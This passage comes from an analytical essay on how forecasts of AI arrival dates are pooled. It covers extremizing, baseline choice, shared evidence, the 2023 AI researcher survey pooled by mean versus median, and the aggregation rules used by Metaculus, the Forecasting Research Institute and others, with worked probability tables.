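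If the pooled probability of arrival after 2050 is above 50%, extremizing raises it. With $d = 1.73$, a pooled probability of 80% rises to about 92%, because the odds go from 4 to 11. Extremizing still thins the tail, but only after the group's median year. If everyone on the panel had the slow forecaster's curve, with a median in 2096, extremizing would raise the probability of arrival after 2050 from 78.7% to 90.5%. It would slightly lower the probability of arrival after 2100, from 47.7% to 46.0%, and cut the probability of arrival after 2226 from 13.5% to 3.9%.

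A pooled curve may also level off because some forecasters assign a probability to "never". When the three panelists assigned it 1%, 10% and 30%, the odds pool had a floor of 7.3%. Extremizing lowers that floor to 1.2%. If the pooled probability of "never" were instead above 50%, there would be no median year, and extremizing would raise the late-arrival probability in every year.

These results depend on which pool the analyst extremizes. Extremizing the panel's linear pool with $d = 1.73$ gives a 32.0% probability of arrival after 2050 and 5.9% after 2100. The probability after 2100 is 37 times that of the extremized odds pool, because most of the linear pool's tail still comes from the slow forecaster. Raising the density log pool's density to the same power and rescaling it increases the hazard from 0.053 to 0.092, which moves the median from the end of 2039 to 2034.

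Extremizing also magnifies any error already in the odds pool. The newcomer with a median in 2028 had a tiny late-arrival probability that came from a fitted curve. Adding that forecast lowered the pool's probability of arrival after 2050 to 3.0% without extremizing. With extremizing at $d = 1.73$, adding it lowers the probability from 25.7% to 0.25%.

### Choosing the baseline

Pushing forecasts away from 50% makes sense if the forecasters would have said 50% before seeing any evidence. Lichtendahl and colleagues define extremizing instead as moving away from the base rate. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, they consider a 40% forecast of rain more extreme than a 30% one. If the baseline odds are $O_0(t)$, the formula becomes

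$$O_{\text{ext}}(t) = O_0(t)\left(\frac{O_{\text{pool}}(t)}{O_0(t)}\right)^{d}$$

Extremizing with $d = 1.73$ turns a pooled 30% forecast of rain into 19% if the baseline is 50%, and into 53% if the baseline is 10%. The 53% forecast is better if the forecasters have separate reasons to think rain is more likely than usual.

Lichtendahl and colleagues explain that extremizing usually removes the extra copies of the prior in the forecasts. If the analyst assumes a prior of 50% when the forecasters started from 10%, extremizing removes the wrong prior.

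Extremizing a timeline requires a baseline probability of arrival by each year. The ordinary formula uses 50% for every year, which implies a prior with a 50% chance of arrival by next month and the same chance of arrival by 2500. This prior is implausible because it makes the milestone equally likely to arrive at once or never.

Choosing a different baseline can reverse the effect of extremizing on the probability of late arrival. The table shows the odds pool with each panelist's curve as the baseline in turn, using $d = 1.73$.

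| Baseline | After 2050 | After 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No extremizing | 35.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% in every year | 25.7% | 0.16% |
| Slow forecaster's curve | 11.8% | 0.17% |
| Middle forecaster's curve | 39.0% | 2.3% |
| Fast forecaster's curve | 65.0% | 26.2% |

If the shared starting point was the fast forecaster's curve, the panel's pooled forecast is evidence for later arrival, and extremizing moves the forecast even later. The probability of arrival after 2100 then rises more than tenfold, whereas extremizing from the 50% baseline cuts it by a factor of 15.

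A base rate can't be calculated because there are no past arrivals to count. An analyst could instead use an older survey as the baseline, assuming it shows what people thought before they had the current evidence. If forecasts have moved earlier since then, extremizing would push the pooled forecast earlier still. But this approach treats the whole change as a response to evidence, when some of it may come from fashion or from surveying different people.

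### When forecasters share their evidence

The argument for extremizing is weaker for AI timelines than in the coin example, because AI forecasters share much of their evidence and can often see one another's forecasts. Neyman warns about the same problem with medical tests in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). If one test tends to give a false positive whenever another does, a patient who treats two positive results as independent will become too confident of having the disease.

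Lichtendahl and colleagues work out how shared evidence changes the right pooled forecast. In their example, two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Both start at 50%, with every default rate equally likely, and each sees the outcomes of two past loans. If both loans defaulted, an expert says 75%. When both experts say 75%, the right pooled forecast depends on the overlap:

| Loans both experts saw | Different loans in total | Right pooled forecast | Power on the pooled odds |
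|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 83% | 1.46 |
| 1 | 3 | 80% | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2 | 75% | 1 |

The right power can also be below 1. Suppose the experts have one loan in common, and one says 75% while the other says 50%. The first saw two defaults, so the shared loan defaulted and the second expert's other loan did not. Two of the three loans defaulted, which supports a forecast of 60%. The linear pool gives 62.5% and the odds pool 63.4%, because both count the shared default twice. Getting 60% from the odds pool takes a power of about 0.74, which moves the forecast toward 50%. Lichtendahl and colleagues call this anti-extremizing.

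They also consider a larger group in which every pair of experts has evidence with the same correlation $\rho$. On the scale that their model uses to measure evidence, the right factor is

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For three experts, the extremizing factor is 3 when the evidence is uncorrelated, 1.5 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.07 at 0.9. For a thousand experts, it is about 2.0 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.11 at 0.9. A large survey therefore doesn't justify much extremizing if its respondents mostly rely on the same evidence.

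Evidence from forecasting in practice gives this some support. Lichtendahl and colleagues cite Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's finding that extremizing doesn't help much with teams of superforecasters (people with very good forecasting records) who share information well. AI forecasters who publish their reasoning and read each other's work resemble such a team more than they resemble people watching separate coin flips. They surely have some private evidence, such as experience inside different laboratories, but it is hard to tell how much their forecasts depend on it.

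Fitting $d$ to past forecasts would avoid guessing the overlap, but a power fitted to other questions may not suit AI timelines. The 2014 model used geopolitical forecasts about events that resolved soon enough to score. Forecasters on such questions may each find different news reports, while forecasts for 2060 depend more on shared assumptions about how AI progress works. The fitted power also corrects for forecasters' overconfidence or underconfidence, which may differ between questions about next year and questions about the next 50 years. If timeline forecasters are overconfident, the right power could be below 1 even if their evidence is partly independent.

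Extremizing doesn't always make forecasts too confident, because the analyst can set $d$ near 1, or below it, when forecasters share most of their evidence. But 1.73 is a poor default for AI timelines, because it is a compromise for analysts who know nothing about the overlap in evidence, and here the overlap is probably large. A lower power makes the far tail much heavier. With $d = 0.8$ and a baseline of 50%, the panel's odds pool gives a 38.0% probability of arrival after 2050 and 4.8% after 2100. The probability for 2100 is 30 times what the pool gives with $d = 1.73$.

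## A survey of AI researchers pooled by mean and by median

Adamczewski pooled the 2023 answers to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in more than one way. Comparing the results can show how much the choice of pooling rule matters when hundreds of real people give messy, rounded and sometimes extreme answers, which an example with three invented forecasters cannot.

### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues. In October 2023, it emailed 18,459 working addresses and offered $50 for taking part, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It received 2,778 responses (15%).

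The survey assigned questions to respondents at random. Of these respondents, 1,714 forecast *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 forecast *full automation of labor* (FAOL), when machines can do the same for every occupation. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption by employers.

Half of each group got the fixed-years wording. The first two horizons were 10 and 20 years for both milestones, and the third was 40 years for HLMI but 50 for FAOL. The other half got the fixed-probabilities wording.

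Adamczewski's comparison of pooling rules uses the 2023 answers, which are now three years old. They are useful here for testing methods, not as a guide to what researchers currently think. Opinion was already moving quickly, and Grace and colleagues found that the pooled 50% date for HLMI was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts has since published the 2024 wave as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle ending "sooner than we thought".

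### The original curves and the preferred one

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers and took the mean of the curves at each year. This is a linear pool with equal weights, and it combines both wordings. The first wave of the survey, in 2016, used the same method, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) calls the result a "mixture" distribution.

The best-known result is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this a "median estimate". It is the median of the pooled curve, meaning the year in which the average probability reaches 50%, though the term is easy to misread as the middle researcher's date.

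Adamczewski compares the original curves with the one he prefers:

| Curve | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues give 2116 rather than 2110 for the FAOL 50% date.)

Besides using a different pooling rule for the last row, Adamczewski merged the answers to the two questions and replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass exactly through all three of a person's answers. He merged the questions because they describe nearly the same event and because readers given two dates tend to repeat only one. He checked 20 articles that cite the survey and found that seven reported a date for at least one milestone. Six of those reported HLMI alone, and none reported FAOL alone.

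Anyone who compares 2073 with 2047 might therefore conclude that the median adds 26 years to the forecast. It doesn't.

### Separating the median from the merger

Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight, so the mean of the merged answers is the average of the pooled HLMI and FAOL curves. In 2110 those curves are at 80% and 50%, which puts the merged mean at 65%. His median curve had already reached 80% in 2103. The mean therefore leaves a 35% probability of arrival after 2110, while the median leaves less than 20%.

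The 2050 and 2100 estimates in the table below are linear interpolations between published dates, including Grace and colleagues' 10% date of 2037 for FAOL. The true curves bend, so the estimates could be off by about five percentage points.

| Answers and rule | After 2050 | After 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 49% | 25% |
| FAOL, mean | 81% | 55% |
| Merged, mean | 65% | 40% |
| Merged, median | 78% | 23% |

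On the merged answers, switching from the mean to the median raises the probability of arrival after 2050 by about 13 points and lowers the probability of arrival after 2100 by about 17. The drop in the post-2100 probability roughly cancels the effect of the merger, which had raised it from 25% to 40%. The published HLMI curve and Adamczewski's preferred one therefore give similar probabilities of arrival after 2100, 25% and 23%, and a reader who compared only those two curves could miss both changes.

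Pooling by mean or by median makes little difference to the 50% dates. The mean of the merged answers reaches 50% in the 2070s, about when the median does, so nearly all of the shift from 2047 to 2073 comes from adding the FAOL answers. Adamczewski also reports that when he kept the questions separate, his median and flexible curves gave 50% dates very similar to the original ones. For HLMI alone, the probability of arrival after 2050 should therefore be close to one half whether the answers are pooled by mean or by median.

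(The equal weights matter too. If every answer counted once, HLMI would have more than two thirds of the weight, and the mean's probability of arrival after 2100 would be about 34% instead of 40%.)

The fixed-years answers allow a check that needs no fitted curves, because the respondents gave probabilities directly. Subtracting the mean and median answers from 100% gives these late-arrival probabilities:

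| Milestone takes longer than | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10 years | 82% | 90% |
| HLMI, 20 years | 65% | 70% |
| HLMI, 40 years | 45% | 50% |
| FAOL, 10 years | 94% | 100% |
| FAOL, 20 years | 88% | 98% |
| FAOL, 50 years | 75% | 90% |

Pooling by median gives late arrival a higher probability than pooling by mean in every row. The largest gap, 15 percentage points, is for FAOL arriving after 50 years, or after 2073. These figures come only from the half of the sample with the later forecasts, and the questions don't cover dates far enough ahead to show the median probability of arrival overtaking the mean.

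### Why the curves cross

Adamczewski also plotted the mean and the median of the same gamma curves, so that only the pooling rule differed, for HLMI, FAOL and four single occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. In all six plots the median curve starts below the mean, which makes arrival look later, and eventually rises above it. The median curve concentrates its probability in a shorter period.

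This happens because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Dissenters can only pull the mean up in an early year, when most respondents' estimates are near 0%, and down in a late year, when most are near 100%. The median stays close to the majority's estimate in both cases.

The FAOL answers show this most clearly. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave very low probabilities and a minority gave much higher ones, so the mean is far above the median. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form two big clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. By 2200, the median has passed the mean. For 2500, a majority thought FAOL was nearly certain to have arrived, but a substantial minority didn't, which keeps the mean well below the median.

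Suppose, as an extreme case, that every respondent is certain of the arrival date, and that 30% expect arrival before 2050 and a total of 70% expect it before 2200. The mean probability of arrival by a given year is then the share of respondents whose dates have passed, which leaves a 70% chance of arrival after 2050 and a 30% chance after 2200. The median probability jumps from 0% to 100% once half the dates have passed, which leaves a 100% chance of arrival after 2050 and a 0% chance after 2200.

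Real respondents are less certain than this, and the HLMI answers never split into two strong clusters. The same effect still occurs in a weaker form, which is why the HLMI curves also cross.

The clusters also make the FAOL median fragile around the year when half the group has moved from low to high probabilities, because a median can jump when a group splits into two camps. FAOL has half the weight in the merged sample, so Adamczewski's preferred curve may share some of this fragility, although the less polarized HLMI answers should fill part of the gap between the clusters.

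### Why the other rules failed

Adamczewski could not average the dates because the enormous answers described earlier dominated the mean. Even at the 50% level for HLMI, the median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310 years.

The odds pool failed for a different reason. In nearly every year, many of the fitted curves had values that a computer can't distinguish from 0% or 100%, and one such value can determine the pooled result regardless of the other forecasts. Standard computer arithmetic also treated the two extremes differently. It can store a probability of one in a billion billion, but it rounds one minus that number to exactly 1. A near-certain forecast of arrival by a given year therefore forced the pooled probability to 100%, leaving no chance of later arrival, while an equally extreme forecast against arrival didn't force it to 0%. More careful arithmetic could fix the rounding,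 but many respondents had entered 0% or 100% themselves. In the merged sample, at least a quarter of the curves are at or very near 100% by 2103.

Winsorizing prevents a few extreme probabilities from determining the pooled result, so Adamczewski tried it with several limits. For both HLMI and FAOL, the odds pool roughly equalled the mean when he raised probabilities below 10% to 10% and lowered those above 90% to 90%. He considers those limits extreme because the survey asked half the respondents for their 10% and 90% dates. It would be odd to ask for these probabilities and then distrust anything beyond them.

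Polarized answers would produce a similar match. Suppose 40 of 100 respondents are certain that a milestone will arrive after a given year, and the other 60 are certain that it will arrive before then.

| Rule | Late-arrival probability |
|---|---|
| Mean | 40% |
| Odds pool, limits of 10% and 90% | 39% |
| Odds pool, limits of 1% and 99% | 29% |
| Odds pool, limits of 0.1% and 99.9% | 20% |
| Median | 0% |

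When a group splits this way, with a share $s$ at 100% and the rest at 0%, winsorizing turns the two answers into odds of $L$ and $1/L$. The pooled odds are then

$$L^{s}\cdot L^{-(1-s)} = L^{\,2s-1}$$

Near an even split, the pooled probability changes one for one with $s$ if $L = e^2$, or about 7.4. That corresponds to limits of about 12% and 88%, close to the ones Adamczewski found by trial and error. The survey's answers are more varied than this calculation assumes, but it suggests that the match reflects how polarized the answers are more than how far to trust a forecast of 1%.

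### Wording matters as much as pooling

Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-years group reached a 50% chance of HLMI at 34 years, twice the fixed-probabilities group's 17 years. Medians show a similar gap, with the median fixed-years respondent giving HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years and the median fixed-probabilities respondent placing a 50% chance 20 years away. The survey assigned the wordings at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap.

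In the fixed-years wording, the probability that HLMI arrives after 2043, the end of this survey's 20-year horizon, is 65% under the mean and 70% under the median. Switching to the fixed-probabilities wording lowers the median figure to 50%. Keeping the fixed-years wording but asking about FAOL instead of HLMI raises it to 98%. At this horizon, both wording changes therefore matter several times as much as the pooling rule. For arrival after 2100, the pooling rule changes the merged answers by about 17 points, roughly as large an effect as merging the two questions.

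The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is hard to explain as a real difference in expectations, because machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the pooled 50% date for FAOL has been more than 60 years later than the date for HLMI in all three waves they report. Only the HLMI group was asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the FAOL group first considered a series of specific occupations, ending with one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Either difference might have contributed to the gap.

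In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, lists this inconsistency among the survey's most serious limitations. No pooling rule can repair it. Combining the answers to both wordings produces a curve somewhere between the two sets, and its position depends on how many people got each version. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the question "undefined or unstable" rather than say that the experts disagree. He still prefers to combine the versions because he thinks most readers will remember only one headline number.

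### Curve fitting matters less, except far out

Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the original gamma fits were extremely poor. The fitting method minimized squared differences in probability, so a miss of five percentage points counted the same at 99% as at 50%. When a gamma curve couldn't match all three answers, the method often matched two and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. A different error measure, which penalizes misses near 0% and 100% more heavily, removed the worst fits.

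The pooled curve hardly moved, whichever error measure or curve family Adamczewski used, and he writes that he doesn't fully understand why. Averaging probably explains part of this. If 15% of respondents each lost ten percentage points of late-arrival probability to a bad fit, the mean would fall by only 1.5 points.

This reassurance doesn't apply to the date of 2843 for an 80% chance of FAOL. The fixed-years respondents answered no questions about dates after 2073, and at least 15% of them gave FAOL a 0% chance by then. Any curve that stays near zero for 50 years fits such answers, whether it then rises within decades or takes millennia. The year when the mean reaches 80% must therefore depend partly on which of these curves the software picked. Some of the long tail reflects stated opinion, since at least 15% of the fixed-probabilities group put their 90% date for FAOL at least 500 years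 away, but the exact year deserves very little weight.

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean, and he calls the mean a reasonable option. He is much more confident about showing the spread of individual forecasts around the pooled curve, whichever pooling rule is used. The middle half of the merged forecasts for arrival by 2103 runs from 25% to 100%. The preferred curve gives a 20% chance of arrival after that year, but a quarter of the respondents put that chance at 75% or more, and another quarter put it at practically zero.

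## How other published AI timelines are pooled

Adamczewski could compare pooling rules on the researcher survey because he had every respondent's answers. For most other timelines, readers see only one combined curve or a single year, often with a brief description of how the analyst arrived at it. They may be unable to tell whether a reported "median" is the middle forecaster's date or the midpoint of an averaged curve, as the researcher survey's 2047 is.

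### Metaculus and its recency weights

Metaculus is a forecasting website open to the public. A chart in Toby Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought shows the site's average forecast of the time until AGI falling from about 50 years to about 5 over a five-year period. Each average is a single waiting time, so the chart doesn't give the probability that AGI will arrive after 2050.

The site's main combined forecast is called the Community Prediction. As the Metaculus FAQ explains, it uses only the latest forecast from each person and gives newer forecasts more weight. Metaculus numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1, and forecast number $n$ gets the weight

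$$w(n) \propto e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

With this formula, old forecasts lose influence much faster in a large group than in a small one.

| Share of the total weight | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Newest forecast | 5.4% | 1.6% |
| Newest tenth of forecasts | 43% | 81% |
| Oldest half of forecasts | 3.7% | under 0.01% |

In a group of $N$ people, about $\sqrt{N}$ new forecasts are enough to change the result substantially. The newest 10 forecasts out of 100 have 43% of the weight, and the newest 32 out of 1,000 have 41%. This lets the Community Prediction respond quickly to news, but it also makes the late tail of a popular question depend on who has updated recently. If people who forecast early dates follow AI news more closely and update more often, the late tail will shrink even if nobody changes their mind.

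The order of the forecasts can matter a lot. If an analyst averages the three-forecaster panel's curves with these weights, and the slow forecaster's answer is the oldest and the fast forecaster's is the newest, the probability of arrival after 2050 is 31.2%. Reversing the order raises it to 47.5% and doubles the probability of arrival after 2100, from 11.2% to 22.4%.

Metaculus also withdraws a forecast automatically, by default after 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the forecaster confirms or changes it. On a question open for 40 years, a forecast could remain in the pool for four years without the forecaster looking at it.

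### Averaged curves or a median?

The Metaculus FAQ describes the Community Prediction as a median of user forecasts weighted by recency. That definition is clear enough for yes-or-no questions, and *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis of Metaculus forecasts on such questions, describes it the same way. On a question about a date, however, each person submits a probability distribution. The FAQ doesn't give a separate rule for combining these distributions, and older descriptions of the site refer to a weighted community distribution, which sounds more like an average.

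The best evidence suggests that Metaculus combines forecasts by averaging them. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) studied forecasts that Metaculus users made in 2022, and several of its authors worked at Metaculus. For questions with a continuous range of answers, the paper describes the combined forecast as a weighted sum of the individual densities, where the weights can depend on how recent a forecast is and on the forecaster's record. The study itself used equal weights, and it treated its one yes-or-no question differently.

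Their continuous questions were about case counts and numbers of places, not dates, but Metaculus collects both kinds of forecast through the same interface. It therefore probably combines date forecasts in a linear pool with recency weights, and the headline date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. If so, the far tail follows the forecasters who predict the latest dates, as in any linear pool, provided they have updated recently enough to keep some weight. A weighted median would instead give the panel a 30.1% probability of arrival after 2050, whatever order the three people forecast in, because none of them has more than half the weight.

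An averaged curve can also keep probability on outcomes that well-informed people would consider impossible. A week before one of the mpox questions resolved, Canada had already reported 260 cases, but the combined forecast still gave a 10% chance that the final cumulative total would be 38 or fewer. Similarly, an averaged AI timeline that includes old forecasts could keep probability on years that have already passed.

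Until November 2024, Metaculus maintained a second combined forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which used a model to recalibrate forecasters and weight them by their past performance. Its history is still available. Anyone comparing an old Metaculus timeline with a current one should check which of the two forecasts the old chart used.

### Where the Metaculus curve stops

Every date question on Metaculus covers a limited range of years. If the upper end is open, forecasters can assign probability to dates beyond it, but they can't say how that probability is spread across those dates. For example, the question of when a SpaceX Super Heavy booster would fly had an upper limit of March 29, 2022. The booster hadn't flown by then, so the question resolved as later than that date.

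According to the documentation for software that submits forecasts to Metaculus, a date forecast normally consists of 201 points on the cumulative curve. If the range has an open upper end, the last point can be at most 99.9%, and the remainder is the combined probability of all later dates and "never". If the range ends in 2200, two forecasters who each leave 20% beyond it look identical there, even if one puts that 20% on AGI arriving in 2210 and the other puts it on "never". The pooled curve therefore shows the total probability beyond the range but not how it is distributed, so a reader can't calculate a halving time or a hazard there.

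The software also limits how confident a forecast can be. Each point on the cumulative curve must be at least 0.005 percentage points above the one before it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site adds a thin uniform layer to every density to prevent extreme scores. On a question that runs from 2025 to 2125 in 200 equal steps, someone who is sure that AGI will arrive by 2040 must still put at least 0.75% on the 150 steps after 2050 and at least 0.1% beyond the range. This works much like winsorizing and hardly affects an average of the curves, but an analyst who downloaded them and averaged the odds would get a noticeably heavier tail than the forecasters intended.

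Forecasters may not think much about the tail in the first place. They build their curves from up to five bell-like components, which they position and widen with sliders. *Metaculus and medians* discusses a community forecast of infections whose mean was nearly 19 times its headline median, with almost two thirds of that mean coming from the top 5% of the distribution. The essay suggests that forecasters had probably paid close attention to the middle of their curves and very little to the ends. McAndrew and colleagues similarly found that people who drew their forecasts on a logarithmic scale produced long upper tails, perhaps without meaning to. (The long tails may still have improved their scores, because the outbreak grew larger than most of them expected.)

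Metaculus dates may also be too early. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) points out that a forecaster who is scored when an event happens gets the reward sooner if it happens soon. It gives the example of a best-of-three match in which Alice leads by one game. She can win in the second game but can't lose until the third. A forecaster who prefers earlier rewards will care more about scoring well if Alice wins quickly, and so will overstate her chance of winning. AGI questions have the same asymmetry, since AGI can arrive early but nobody can establish early that it won't arrive.

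Hoga and Lehmann derive the curve that such a forecaster should report to get the best discounted score. For a constant hazard $h$ and a yearly discount rate $r$, on a question with a very long range, their formula reduces to a reported hazard of $h + r$. Metaculus's logarithmic score gives the same result. With a discount rate of only 2%, the slow panelist would report a hazard of 0.03 instead of 0.01. That would cut their stated probability of arrival after 2050 from 78.7% to 48.7%, and after 2100 from 47.7% to 10.9%.

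Real forecasters surely don't optimize this carefully, and many care about being right for its own sake. But Hoga and Lehmann find strong evidence in Metaculus tournament data that people shift their forecasts in the direction the incentive favors. Because this shift moves everyone's dates the same way, neither averaging the curves nor taking their median would correct it.

### The expert panel's medians and its pooled curves

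The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI forecasts quoted earlier come from a survey of its standing panel, conducted between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and published in June. Panelists estimated the chance of agreement before 2100 that AGI exists and then, assuming agreement, the date. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

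Superforecasters gave almost the same answers as the experts. Both groups' median probability was 80%, and the median date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

The general public was much further from the experts on a nearer milestone in the same survey. The panelists forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. A pool of all three groups would depend heavily on how many people came from each. (These forecasts are also aging quickly. Experts expected the longest such task to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.)

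For the single forecaster described earlier, multiplying the experts' two medians gave a late-arrival probability of 60% at 2050. In a group, however, the middle answers to two questions may come from different people. Three invented panelists show how far off the multiplication can be:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | After 2050 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 20% | 81% |
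| Second | 80% | 90% | 28% |
| Third | 30% | 50% | 85% |
| Median of the column | 80% | 50% | 81% |

The medians of the two questions match the real survey's, but the median late-arrival probability is 81%, not 60%. The linear pool gives 65%. If the panelists who think AGI most likely also expect it soonest, the same panelist gives the median answer to both questions, and multiplying the medians gives the correct result. That seems plausible for a real panel, though the published medians aren't enough to confirm it.

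A median also leaves the average uncertain. If the median forecast in a large panel is an 80% probability of agreement before 2100, the mean could be as low as about 40%, if the lower half all say 0% and the rest say 80%, or as high as about 90%, if the upper half all say 100% and the rest say 80%. A linear pool could therefore put anywhere from about 10% to 60% on agreement after 2100 or never, compared with 20% for the median. Skeptics have more room to pull the average down from 80% than optimists have to pull it up, so the pooled tail is probably heavier than the median's.

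When the institute's researchers do pool distributions, they use the curves fitted to each person's answers. The variance of a linear pool of those curves can be split into the forecasters' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them. Karger and colleagues used this kind of split for their economic forecasts.

A median date leaves out both parts. If every expert became twice as uncertain about when AGI would arrive but kept the same median, the reported median would still be 2050, though the quartiles would move apart.

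The institute reports averages instead of medians for the part of the same survey that asked panelists to divide their probability among levels of impact that AI might have by 2040. Experts gave an average of 11% to the highest level, a change comparable to the rise of humans. Averages suit such a question because they always add up to 100% across the levels, which medians may not, and because they reflect the views of a minority.

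### Pooling fitted gamma curves

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, used a pooling rule that rarely appears elsewhere. It fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers, as the original analysis of the larger researcher survey did. It then took the median of each of the curves' two parameters, one that sets the shape and one that stretches the curve along the time axis, instead of averaging the curves. The combined forecast is the gamma curve with those two median values.

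On the three-forecaster panel, this method returns the middle forecaster's curve, because an exponential is a gamma curve with a shape of 1 and all three panelists share that shape. With real answers, the shape may come from one respondent and the stretch from another, so the result needn't match anyone's forecast or the median curve at any given year. Its tail always ends up falling at a steady exponential rate, and its cumulative probability always approaches 100%. Respondents who expect a wait of centuries would give a linear pool a slowly falling tail, but they can't do so here unless there are enough of them to move the median stretch.

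The other aggregate came from work on a review of timeline forecasts that the research group Epoch AI compiled in 2023. Ord notes that every curve in Epoch's summary took at least 50 years to climb from 10% to 90%. While adding a new group forecast to the review, David Atkinson tried a different way of combining the individual forecasts behind it. He fitted a gamma curve to each forecast and combined the curves with the odds pool.

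| End of period | Probability of AGI by then | Late-arrival probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 28% | 72% |
| 2050 | 59% | 41% |
| 2100 | 89% | 11% |

Atkinson described the result as similar to the group's own aggregate, but slightly earlier at both ends and slightly later in between. The odds pool would be expected to move the late end earlier if a few forecasters had late tails that the others didn't share.

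The three published probabilities also imply that the late-arrival probability shrinks by about 2.8% a year between 2030 and 2050, and by about 2.6% a year between 2050 and 2100. A nearly constant hazard is expected because the hazard of a gamma curve approaches a constant over time, and the odds pool eventually averages those constants. If the hazard stayed at 2.6% after 2100, the probability of arrival after 2200 would be about 0.8%.

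These figures are almost four years old, and many forecasters have changed their dates since, so the figures are a poor guide to what forecasters believe in late 2026. Even in 2023, the 11% probability of arrival after 2100 didn't reflect the group's range of opinion well, because the pooling rule that produced it gives so little influence to forecasters who expect later dates than the rest.

### Mixing three experts

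Ord favors the linear pool, although he doesn't present it as a technical choice. His essay shows three forecasts from 2023 of when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. They came from Kokotajlo, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who was known for predicting late dates. Ord writes that one "could do a lot worse" than to take a mixture of the three.

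Ord's reason fits the usual interpretation of a mixture, in which one of the forecasters is right but nobody knows which. Well-informed people disagree, and anyone who adopts a narrow range of dates has to assume that peers whose forecasts fall outside it are very unlikely to see things more clearly. Ord thinks this assumption is hard to justify, especially when the peers come from different fields and have evidence that no single person is well placed to judge.

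The three curves had roughly the same shape, stretched by different amounts. Averaging their dates would produce a curve of that shape with an intermediate stretch, whereas averaging their probabilities gives a broader mixture whose tail follows Erdil's. Since 2023, Kokotajlo's dates have moved later and Erdil's earlier. As the forecasts converge, the choice between the two methods matters less, and a larger share of the remaining spread comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty.

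Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. An exponential distribution, which assumes a constant hazard, would leave only 0.3% with the same median. Ord doesn't state a probability for arrival after 2050, but a smooth curve through his median and the ends of his range would put it at roughly a third.

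This is one person's forecast, but Ord has already widened it to allow for other people's views, which complicates pooling it again. If every forecaster followed his advice, each curve would include a late tail taken from the skeptics, and an analyst who treated the broad curves as independent support for late arrival would count the same skeptics several times. In the extreme case, everyone would submit the same broad curve, and averaging the probabilities, odds or dates would give the same answer as taking the median.

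### Medians of medians

Some forecasting surveys reduce each person's view to one year before they combine anything. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario reviews a survey of forecasts for 2025 in which more than 400 people took part. The combined forecast for each question was the median of the forecasters' own medians. For AI better than humans at every cognitive task, which the survey also calls HLMI, the median was 2030. (The AI researcher survey uses the same name for a more demanding milestone that covers every task, physical ones included.)

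A median of medians is easy to calculate, and a few extreme answers can't distort it much. If it is 2030, about half of the participants thought AI was at least 50% likely to reach the milestone by then. But it doesn't show how likely they thought arrival after 2050 was. If everyone were certain of 2030, a linear pool would put zero probability on arrival after 2050 or never. If half the group instead gave a 50% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 50% chance of "never", while the other half was certain of "never", the pool would put 75% on arrival after 2050 or never, and the median of medians could still be 2030.

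The answer is presumably far from both extremes. Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone was also 2030, and he put a little more than 10% probability on the years after 2050. Participants with later medians probably put more there, but nobody can calculate how much more from the headline.

Participants with medians of 2030 or earlier did about as well on the survey's 2025 questions as those with later medians, so accuracy on those questions gives an analyst little reason to weight either group's tail more heavily. A linear pool with equal weights would need each participant's probability of arrival after 2050, which can't be calculated from a median date alone.

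## Which pooling methods have predicted best

Nobody can yet score a pooled forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Researchers have scored the same pooling rules on other questions, including ones about geopolitical events, inflation, epidemics and stock market losses. Some of these tests use yes-or-no questions, which are like asking whether AI will arrive by a given year. Others use full distributions over a quantity, which are closer to a timeline and are needed to test date averaging.

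### Yes-or-no questions

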